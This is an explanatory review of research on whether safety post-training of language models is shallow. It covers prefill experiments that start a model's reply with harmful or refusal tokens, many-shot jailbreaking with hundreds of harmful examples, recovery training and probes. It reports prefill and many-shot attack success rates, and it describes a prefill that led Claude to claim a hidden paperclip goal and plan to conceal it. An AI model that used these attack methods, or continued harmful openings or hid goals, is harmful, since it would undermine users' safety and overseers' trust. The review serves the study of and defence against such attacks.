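Lyu and colleagues assume that, for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety training data, the base model assigns each next token a probability arbitrarily close to 1 when given enough of the preceding text.

The assumption matters because near-certain predictions are hard to move. A language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The effect of a small change in the weights on the probabilities is therefore the product of two factors: how much the weights change the scores, and how much the scores change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues assume that the first factor never exceeds some constant C. They show that the second is below √(2ε) when one token has a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, then,

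‖∇p(· | x, y_1, …, y_t)‖ < C√(2ε) for all t > t_c,

where the left side measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to the weights. With ε at 0.01, the limit is about 0.14C.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's logit (its score before softmax) has a magnitude of 1 minus the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1% and a later word 99%, the magnitudes are 0.99 and 0.01. Training on complete refusals would then mainly teach the model to start them, since it could already continue them.

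A theorem extends the argument from a single update to a whole run of supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training. Under the theorem's conditions, predictions after t_c stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the closeness comes partly from a condition that limits the learning rate so that the weights move little in total. The limit gets tighter as the chosen distance shrinks.

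The assumption of near-certainty is the bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off. They argue that probabilities of around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, but say that their measurements support only a soft version of the assumption.

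At a probability of 0.5, the bound is uninformative. With ε at 0.5, it equals C, but the true value is never more than half of C because the second factor can't exceed 0.5 for any set of probabilities. In fine-tuning, a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets a force of 0.5, about half that of a completely unexpected token. Refusals also contain many more late tokens than early ones; one that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. The soft version can explain why later positions change less per token, but not, by itself, why they would hardly change at all.

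*Rethinking Deep Alignment* argues instead that the training signal is too weak at later positions. It gives two reasons. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes to few predictions besides its own. Late predictions also depend on longer contexts, which supposedly dilutes the signal. On this view, the base model's behavior persists late in a reply because training never finished replacing it.

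As evidence, the paper counts "base-favored tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the post-trained model. Harmful contexts had about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if post-training raises some of them, it must lower others. Any model that differs from its base model will therefore have base-favored tokens, however complete its training. The paper also interprets the high early count as a struggle between the old and new preferences, and the lower late count as a lack of training signal, so it's hard to see what count would have contradicted the account. The comparison used the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which comes from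 an earlier release, so some of the differences may not come from post-training.

A better way to separate the two accounts is to train a model on text whose later tokens have low probability under the base model. If Lyu and colleagues are right, those tokens should produce a strong signal wherever they appear, but if the signal fades with position, they should have much less effect. Qi and colleagues ran roughly this experiment when they trained on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The training increased divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful text. This favors Lyu and colleagues' account but doesn't refute the other, in which the late signal is weak but not absent.

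### What late agreement can show

The token comparisons may overstate how closely a base model resembles an assistant, which they seem to put at about nine-tenths. In the procedure of Lin and colleagues, the base model predicts each token from the assistant's own preceding words. By the fiftieth token of a reply, it is partway through a polite, well-organized answer, so the likely continuation is also polite and well organized.

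If the base model's top choice differs from the assistant's token at 22.3% of positions, and those positions were spread evenly, a base model writing on its own with greedy decoding would depart from the assistant's answer after four or five tokens on average. It would probably depart sooner, because the differences are more common near the start. Lin and colleagues report that base models tend to end up repeating the question, inventing new ones, adding background, or answering unhelpfully.

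Lin and colleagues conclude that a base model behaves much like its post-trained version when given a suitable prefix. They note that Llama-2-7B can write a fluent answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The". They used this finding to build assistants without further training. With a fixed system prompt and as few as three examples, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or outscored Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on the researchers' evaluation.

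The late agreement shows that the two models make similar predictions given the same assistant-like text. This similarity is a property of the weights, and it counts against the idea that post-training rebuilds the model's knowledge of how to write an answer. But it isn't reversion, because the post-trained model is still producing its usual replies, and its tokens resemble the base model's only because the base model is continuing those replies. The agreement also may not extend to other kinds of text. A comparison confined to assistant replies would miss the poorer prediction of ordinary documents that Li and colleagues found.

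Counting tokens can also badly understate how much behavior has changed. Fei and colleagues used their finding about uncertainty to build a hybrid in which a large base model writes the reply, but a small post-trained model supplies the next word whenever the large model's most probable token falls below a set probability (0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family). The small model affects only about 10% of the tokens.

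In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. The question is how many were not called back. The Llama-2-70b base model gave the wrong answer, 21, without any working. In the hybrid, the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later. The base model then worked through the problem in steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

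The same thing happened on a larger scale. Across 11 benchmarks, the Gemma-2-27b base model averaged 12.4%, and a 2-billion-parameter post-trained model from the same family averaged 55.7%. Together they averaged 70.3%, close to the 74.4% of the post-trained Gemma-2-27b. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, the two models scored 6.7% and 4.7% separately and 86% together.

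The base model evidently had most of the ability already, but showed little of it on these prompts until another model chose a few of the words. Its scores were probably low in large part because it didn't treat the prompts as instructions, a failure that post-training corrects. Refusals similarly depend on their opening words. When Qi and colleagues began the Llama-2-7B base model's replies with "I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 16.4%.

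The 5% to 8% of tokens that shifted in the first analysis could reflect either a superficial change or a thorough one. If those tokens determine who seems to be speaking and what kind of document this is, the unchanged tokens after them will fit that speaker and document. The same pattern would appear under the selection reading or if a block operates mainly at the start of a reply. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the opening themselves.

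### Models whose divergence lasts

Late agreement isn't inevitable. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, to examine whether a request was malicious. They warmed the models up on 100 examples, then used reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, another model scored the response on whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether the response contained anything malicious, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful within safe limits.

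Sun and colleagues then averaged the KL divergence from the starting model at each token position, using all the responses long enough to reach that position. The divergence stayed high deep into the response on safety data but remained very low on general data. Behavior also changed, with the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of its reasoning about risky requests rising from 24.6 to 77.9.

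The starting models, however, belonged to the DeepSeek-R1 family and had already learned to reason and answer questions. The divergence therefore measures how far safety training moved them from an earlier post-trained model rather than from a base model. It shows that post-training can change predictions far into a reply, but it doesn't measure how close the starting models' later tokens were to a base model's.

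Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, also trained models to think about safety first, but with a different result. Their models, built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "refuse" or "comply", and then the reply. A per-token KL analysis showed that the effect of training was concentrated in the assessment and decision. The models still became much safer. With the simpler of two rewards, the Llama model's average share of safe replies across five tests of harmful conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4%.

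That simpler reward may explain why the change was shallow. It depends on whether the decision is right for the conversation and whether some reply follows, but not on what the reply says. Theory predicts no change after the opening when the reward depends only on the opening, and this reward is close to that case. Sun and colleagues used scores that covered the entire response, so training could favor changes anywhere in it. The two projects also differed in their models, data and types of conversation, and Ma and colleagues trained a second version with a judge that did read the reply. Still, the contrast is consistent with the view that the depth of the change depends on which parts of a response are rewarded.

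## Experiments that write the start of the reply

In a prefill experiment, the researcher keeps the model, the question and the chat template the same, supplies the first few tokens of the reply, and lets the model write the rest. Any systematic change in the rest must come from the opening.

The first forty tokens of a harmful answer indicate that the speaker is willing to give one, and they also contain part of the answer. An experiment that supplies them can therefore show that the opening affects the rest of the reply without showing which property of the opening is responsible.

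### Refusal openings and harmful openings

Qi and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions. For the 330 harmful instructions from their token comparison, they first gave base models the opening words of a refusal and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
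| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models can thus usually finish a refusal without safety training, but how often they do depends on its opening words. "I apologize" can lead into many things, and about 14% of the replies after it were still harmful, while "I apologize, but I cannot" leaves little room for anything but a refusal. These figures measure only harm, so a harmless but useless reply would also have counted as safe.

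Qi and colleagues started chat models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gives a harmful reply without these tokens, but it gave one 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40.

The first five tokens produced most of the effect, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points. If the model had needed much of the answer's content to continue it, longer openings should have helped more. The effect seems to depend on the reply having begun as something other than a refusal.

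The rate also levels off well short of 100%. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the replies still weren't harmful. Some of these may be recoveries, and others may just be bad attempts at an answer. (The base model, with no opening at all, fails to give a harmful reply to 31% of the same instructions.)

Sampling can also produce the opening by chance. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, which can make a model choose less probable tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 54.9% of the instructions. They attribute this to the same weakness, since a few unlikely tokens at the start can steer the reply away from a refusal. A language model predicts from the tokens in its context and keeps no separate record of who wrote them, so an opening it samples by chance has the same effect as an identical one that someone supplies.

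### The "secret goal" of making paperclips

A prefill can also change what a model writes about itself. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other AI assistants, and began its reply with the private reasoning "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", then wrote a plan to keep the conversation on the user's needs and avoid any subject that might expose the goal. After this reasoning, it gave its usual kind of answer, a friendly list of bullet points.

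Writing about AI takeover often features an AI that wants to make vast numbers of paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They think the underlying model represents the Assistant as an AI and, when it has to supply a plausible secret goal for that character, draws on the AI characters in its pretraining text.

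That is a convincing account of where the paperclips came from. But the example is poor evidence that the model has a hidden goal, because the opening is already a claim to have one, and the model can hardly continue the sentence without naming it. It's also weak evidence of reversion, because post-trained models draw on pretraining for nearly everything they write, including correct answers about history, and the model followed this reasoning with a standard assistant reply.

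### Base-model text or a consistent character

A prefill may work for one of two reasons. The opening may carry the model past the tokens that post-training changed, so that it then writes what its base model would write. Or the model may still be playing the Assistant, but an Assistant that has apparently begun to answer a harmful request or to hide a goal, and so will most likely continue. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefills to developers partly for a similar effect, to keep Claude in character during role-play.

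The explanations are hard to separate because base models also keep their characters consistent. The explanations differ on whether traits from post-training survive the opening. If the model has returned to the base distribution, it should continue a given opening as its paired base model would, with each kind of continuation equally frequent in both. If it's still playing some version of the Assistant, the two models' continuations should differ, at least in matters that the opening hasn't settled. The deciding experiment is to give both models the same question and opening, sample many continuations from each, and count how often each one gives a harmful answer, breaks off or names paperclips.

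Qi and colleagues started the models' replies with refusals. After "I cannot", neither chat model gave any harmful replies, while their base models gave them 16.4% and 8.7% of the time. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the gaps shrank to 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points. So the chat models still differed measurably from their base models two words into a refusal, although a difference in this direction is the least surprising.

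Nobody appears to have published the same count for harmful openings with a pretrained base model. Qi and colleagues found that the per-token KL divergence falls over the course of a harmful answer, but both explanations predict this, because a character who carries on with a harmful answer would use mostly the same words as a base model continuing one.

Marks and colleagues base their argument about the paperclips on the content of a single completion. Anthropic could run a comparison with the base model, since the same post quotes a short story written by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base model could be run twice, once with text that identifies the speaker as an AI and once without. If paperclips came up only in the first case, that would support the idea that the model was filling in an AI character.

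Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closest to making the missing comparison for harmful openings. They took versions of three chat models, of 8 or 9 billion parameters, with the safety guardrails removed, and retrained them for safety with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. When made to begin with tokens from a known harmful answer, the models gave harmful replies 82% to 89% of the time before this training and 34% to 60% afterward.

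If the prefill had returned the models to their earlier distribution, the second set of figures should have been about as high as the first. The retrained models averaged 45% with a prefill and 23.5% on three sets of harmful requests without one. The prefill therefore undid only about a third of the training's effect, though this is a rough figure because the tests may not have used the same requests. The models were already assistants before the training, so the result can't show how a pretrained base model would have continued. It does show that much of the effect of safety training can remain after a harmful opening.

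In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested harmless preferences, so that safety training couldn't explain the results. They wrote 1,527 either-or questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer to seven paraphrases. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

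When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the position the text argued for 48.6% of the time. In the games example, it continued a half-finished case for blockbusters, wrote that some of its most memorable games were smaller ones, and chose indie games. These shifts were not just random, because in all eight models with enough stable preferences to test, the odds of moving away were at least six times as high when the text argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for it.

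So the opening of a reply doesn't fully determine the rest, and the model can return to its ordinary tendencies. But this doesn't show whether those tendencies come from post-training. If people on the web generally prefer indie games, the base model might drift back to them too.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model whether someone else had written part of its side of the conversation. Across models and types of insertion, detecting the inserted text was almost uncorrelated with resisting it (r = 0.08). In 28% of cases where the inserted text began Claude Opus 4.5's visible answer, the model identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model said the text was foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it stopped following the text.

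This counts against a simple version of the consistency explanation, in which the model carries on because it believes it has committed itself. It does not affect the version based on prediction, because a model can continue a character's speech without any view about who wrote it. The detection measure is also unreliable outside the controlled test. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted transcripts that showed misaligned actions, but Claude Opus 4.6 also disowned most of the successful coding work it was asked about, which it really had done.

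### Training the model to recover

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers that switch to a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the base model late in the reply, and also made it much safer after a harmful opening. They used 256 examples in which a harmful request was followed by a refusal. In half of them the refusal came at once, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, often mid-sentence. To protect ordinary behavior, they mixed in harmless requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own earlier replies.

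| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after a 5-token harmful opening | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful replies after a 40-token harmful opening | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Harmful replies under varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Grade-school math problems solved | 25.5% | 25.2% |

The weakness came from what the training examples covered, so it was not a fixed property of post-trained models. A few hundred examples of another kind were enough to remove most of it at these lengths. Qi and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the retrained model's safety, which suggests that the added examples had extended the block without removing the model's ability to write the harmful text.

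Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers averaging over 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of those answers as prefills. They then looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. After a 500-token opening, the ordinary chat version of Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of the time on four sets of harmful requests. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method to recover refused 47% to 61% of the time. The training still had an effect at 500 tokens, but it no longer gave reliable protection.

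The work of Kumar and colleagues suggests that a model can learn some of this without any examples of recovery. Their method sorts the pairs of safe and unsafe replies from easy to hard and trains in three stages. At the start of each new stage, the current model becomes the reference model, so the penalty for moving away starts again from there. They measured the effect with a quantity they call suppression, which for the token at position t of an unsafe reply is

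δ(t) = ln p_before(token) − ln p_after(token),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the model gives the token before and after safety training. Averaged over the three models and over positions 20 to 100, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. The average rate of harmful replies after a prefill fell from 45% to 23%.

Even a suppression of 3.3 means that standard DPO made a typical token in that range about 27 times less probable (in the geometric mean), and at 9.0 the factor is about 8,000. The training therefore appears to have changed more than the first few tokens. One likely reason is that DPO trains on complete unsafe replies as the rejected examples, so it can directly lower the probability of their later tokens.

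Yet the models with a suppression of 3.3 gave harmful replies to nearly half of the prefills. Suppression measures how improbable one wording has become, so a model can still give a harmful answer in other words. It also compares the models with a chat model stripped of its guardrails, so it doesn't measure their distance from a pretrained base model.

### Recognition of harm deep in a reply

Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that when a chat model carries on with a harmful answer, it still represents the distinction between harmful and harmless text but does not act on it. The other possibility was that the model had lost the distinction at that point.

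Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They interrupted replies every 25 tokens, inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant turn, and recorded the activity at those inserted tokens. A probe trained on these recordings distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy on conversations held back for validation. Probes on the last token the model itself had written did consistently worse. The training recordings covered only the first 500 tokens of a reply, but the probes still detected nearly all harmful prefills at 2,500 tokens.

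A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it or learned it in post-training. A base model probably represents something similar, because it has to infer what kind of document it has been given. Zhang and colleagues describe the signal as the model's innate safety alignment, but a classifier trained on labeled examples can't establish that.

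Their other experiment is better evidence because it tests the model's own behavior. They inserted the same turn-opening tokens partway through a harmful reply and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening alone, but over 95% of the time with the inserted tokens, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Most of the other well-aligned models also passed 95%. Models with weaker safety behavior, such as a DeepSeek model, refused less often, although the probe worked almost perfectly on them too.

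So the model could still refuse throughout the harmful reply, and a few tokens that resembled the start of a turn were enough to make it do so. Here the model returned to its post-trained behavior, whereas the usual worry is that it will revert to base-like behavior. A harmful opening can bring back base-like behavior without erasing what post-training added. The result also fits the idea that safety training attaches refusals mainly to the start of a turn.

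### Access to prefill and recent system cards

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that open-weight models support prefill natively and have to rely mainly on internal safeguards, while closed models typically have external defenses as well. Some hosted models also allow prefill, and Wang and colleagues found 22 that accepted it through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies.

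Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that the restriction introduced with Claude Opus 4.6 still applies to both models, and it advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

The restriction covers what Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill, in which the model completes an unfinished message. In full-turn prefill, someone adds finished messages in the model's voice to the conversation, and the model writes a new one. Anthropic considers full-turn prefill the less powerful technique and tests for it before release, using one model to set up scenarios and another to score the results.

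The scores haven't improved steadily. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely to continue misaligned actions that it had supposedly begun on its own. The UK AI Security Institute saw this in its own tests, though Anthropic did not consider the behavior wholly new or actively dangerous. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to full-turn prefills than Claude Opus 5, but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

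Some of the September tests also prefilled the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. The scores measure how concerning the model's behavior was after the inserted messages. A model could score badly by playing a consistent villain or by writing like its base model, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

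## Experiments that fill the prompt with examples

A researcher can insert hundreds of messages in the model's voice instead of one. If they all show the same behavior, the model often continues it, even when post-training discouraged it.

This is a case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Given several English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the next one. Base models acquire this ability in pretraining because the earlier part of a document helps predict the rest. Post-trained models keep it, so a long prompt can outweigh the tendencies that post-training gave them.

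### Adding up the evidence

In the simplest account, the model assigns probabilities to two hypotheses: that the assistant in this text shows some unusual behavior, B, or that it behaves normally, A. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of B by P(example|B)/P(example|A). Let e be the natural logarithm of that ratio, and suppose it is the same for every example. After n examples,

ln odds(B) = ln starting odds(B) + n × e.

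This is the same calculation as in fine-tuning as conditioning, with examples in the prompt in place of training examples.

Suppose B starts at odds of one in a million and each example is about 22% more probable under B than under A, which adds 0.2 nats to the log odds of B. The natural logarithm of the starting odds is −13.8, so B reaches even odds after about 69 examples. If post-training had instead lowered the starting odds to one in a billion, an attacker would need about 104 examples, only 35 more for a behavior that starts out a thousand times rarer.

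The change also looks sudden. If the odds of B start at one in a million, they are still 100 to 1 against after 46 examples, but 100 to 1 in favor after 92.

Post-training could lower B's starting odds or reduce the evidence each example adds. Only the second can keep a long enough prompt from eliciting the behavior, and a modest reduction isn't enough. At 0.02 nats per example, B still reaches even odds after about 690 examples. To block the behavior at every prompt length, the evidence per example has to fall to zero, or shrink so quickly from one example to the next that the total never gets large enough.

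### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. They assume that the model's distribution over text is a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is better behaved, and α is above zero. On a scale of behavior from −1 to 1, the average score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable: in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must favor P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

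(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, dividing it by a thousand adds just 6.9/β sentences.

Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, as long as the total grows without limit. If each sentence carried half as much evidence as the one before, the total would stay bounded and the argument would fail. The theorem doesn't establish that real models contain a component that behaves badly after every prompt, and the prompt it proves to exist may be longer than a real model can accept.

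To test the idea, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements showing an undesirable trait, such as hostility to immigration, and used it as a stand-in for P₋. They used the copy to generate prompts, fed these to the original chat model one sentence at a time, and classified the replies by hand. After one sentence, the chat model's replies were all still good. For disagreeableness, fitted values of α and β put the turning point at about three sentences, close to where the replies changed.

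The base model, Llama 2 13B, began giving bad replies after a single sentence, but its estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training made the bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each bad sentence had a larger effect. The prompt format may also have affected the comparison, because the chat model's prompts contained markers of conversational turns, while the base model's had only line breaks. The chat model had stayed well behaved when similar statements were separated by line breaks alone.

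### Prompts with hundreds of examples

By 2024, some models could accept prompts as long as several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, an Anthropic study by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, used long prompts to test whether safety training holds up against hundreds of examples of bad behavior. The researchers used a model without harmlessness training to generate question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant complied with requests it should refuse. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation and added a new request at the end.

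Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough for every model tested, including Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The probability of a harmful reply followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−average ln P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−a) + K.

C sets the height of the curve (its intercept), the exponent a sets how quickly the curve falls, and K is the level it approaches. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a sets its slope. Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Larger models learned faster from the examples, so they could be more vulnerable.

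Anil and colleagues then measured how the curve changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, making harmful replies rarer when the prompt held few examples, but neither reduced the exponent. Training the model to give harmless replies after as many as ten bad examples had the same result. In all three cases, the attack needed more examples but still worked.

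That is roughly what the simple account predicts if post-training lowers only the starting odds. But the match is loose, because in the simple account the left side of the formula falls linearly while B is improbable and then decays exponentially, rather than following a power law.

### Models of belief updating

Later work changed the Bayesian account to fit the measured curves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

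ln odds(B) = b + γn^s, with s between 0 and 1.

Here b is the logarithm of the starting odds, and γ now sets the strength of the evidence. Suppose γ is 1 and s is 0.5, so the total evidence is the square root of n. Starting odds of one in a million then take about 191 examples to overcome, and odds of one in a billion take about 429. Lowering the starting odds gives much more protection than it did under the simple account, but enough examples can still overcome them.

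Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples of an assistant agreeing with statements typical of a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also added a vector to the model's internal activity, which in their account shifts b by a fixed amount. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. That data came from other strengths of the added vector, so the test doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of longer prompts. The test was also limited to tasks with only two possible answers.

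Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, include something that the log odds leave out, which is how well the model can perform the behavior at all. In their law, the probability of the next example is

[ρ₁p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₀p₀^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁p₁^(Kn) + ρ₀p₀^(Kn)].

Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the starting probabilities of the behavior shown and of the alternative, p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that these behaviors give to each example, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Each example adds K × ln(p₁/p₀) of evidence. As the number of examples n grows, the expression approaches p₁. If post-training lowered p₁, the model could assign nearly all the probability to the behavior shown and still perform it badly, which would be evidence that post-training had removed the behavior.

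Arora and colleagues fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, and found that the instruct model had lower starting probabilities for unsafe behaviors. But with enough examples, both models gave the behavior shown a probability close to 1. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the starting probabilities but not the knowledge of each task. They don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, because other formulas fitted real models about as well.

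Experiments on toy models suggest that the conclusion depends on how much post-training a model gets. Small models were pretrained on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned on only one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the starting probabilities. More fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four sources, and larger models needed more before this happened. DPO affected that knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did.

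Some results don't fit the idea that examples in the prompt simply add up as evidence. Tülu 3, an open model, sometimes rejects true statements, a behavior it learned in post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3 did this less often with ten examples of the behavior in the prompt than with none. Longer prompts of any kind reduced the behavior, perhaps because they looked less like the training data that had produced it.

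The order of the examples can matter too. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single example of a refusal, placed after the final request, counteracted many harmful examples. If all examples counted equally, one refusal should offset only one harmful example. Chen and colleagues think refusals affect the model's internal activity more strongly than harmful examples do, but position may also matter. When Anil and colleagues put refusals before 205 harmful examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings before and after the examples cut it to 2%.

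### Training that flattens the curve

Contrary to the earlier finding, training can change the slope in at least some cases. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others contained a long run of harmful or insulting replies followed by an appropriate one. This substantially flattened the slope on four sets of test prompts, and often eliminated it. The model could still hold normal conversations and learn a harmless task from examples in the prompt.

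The two studies may disagree because they trained on prompts of different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 bad examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained with 8 to 65 and tested with up to 48. The curve may therefore stay flat only up to the number of examples used in training. On one set of harmful questions, the slope was reduced but not eliminated. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, which is four times as much text as they assumed the model could read.

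Ordinary post-training can also make a model less responsive to examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruct models from three families on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. The instruct model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On standard tests of ability, where examples mainly elicit what the model has already learned, instruct models did as well or better in most comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models strong priors that examples don't easily override. They limited prompts to 1,024 tokens, so more examples might have closed the gap.

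In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models became worse at answering from the other side when instructed to. When they failed, they usually also couldn't identify which of two answers expressed that side.

Although Dierking and colleagues used instructions, their result also matters for examples, because an example provides little evidence for a viewpoint the model can't recognize. But further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability, so the one-sided training probably hadn't erased it.

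### Recent models

The effect of bad examples varies widely among models released in 2026 and depends on how the prompt presents them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked it questions mostly about other topics. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier responses, and the model wrote the next one. In the other, the same text appeared as documents to consult.

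Misaligned answers were 30 percentage points more common with the responses than with the documents for finance, and nearly 32 points for sports. With the documents, they stayed below 1%. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, and several other models showed none. (The researchers also screened GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others.)

The amount of harmful text therefore matters less than whether the model treats it as behavior to continue. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked Gemini to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. *History Anchors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action after three planted harmful steps alone, but did so more than 90% of the time when the system prompt also asked them to stay consistent with those steps. In these cases, the models were partly following an instruction, which post-training teaches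 them to do.

### Copying a pattern or reverting

After hundreds of examples, a post-trained model probably writes much the same text as its paired base model would, given the same prompt. This could technically count as reversion, but the prompt nearly guarantees the agreement, because even models that otherwise behave very differently will continue a long, regular pattern. The same problem arises when the two models agree late in assistant replies.

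The output also doesn't have to look like a base model's default text. With enough examples, Claude 2.0 insulted users but still replied to them in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers in the prompt led ten recent models to make mistakes on problems they could otherwise solve, and that the effect grew with the number of wrong answers. Those models were following a bad pattern, and their mistakes don't suggest a return to web text.

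Arora and colleagues found that the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B generally learned better from examples than the base model did, except on harmful requests. This also counts against a simple return to base behavior, because if the examples merely canceled post-training, the instruct model should have only matched the base model.

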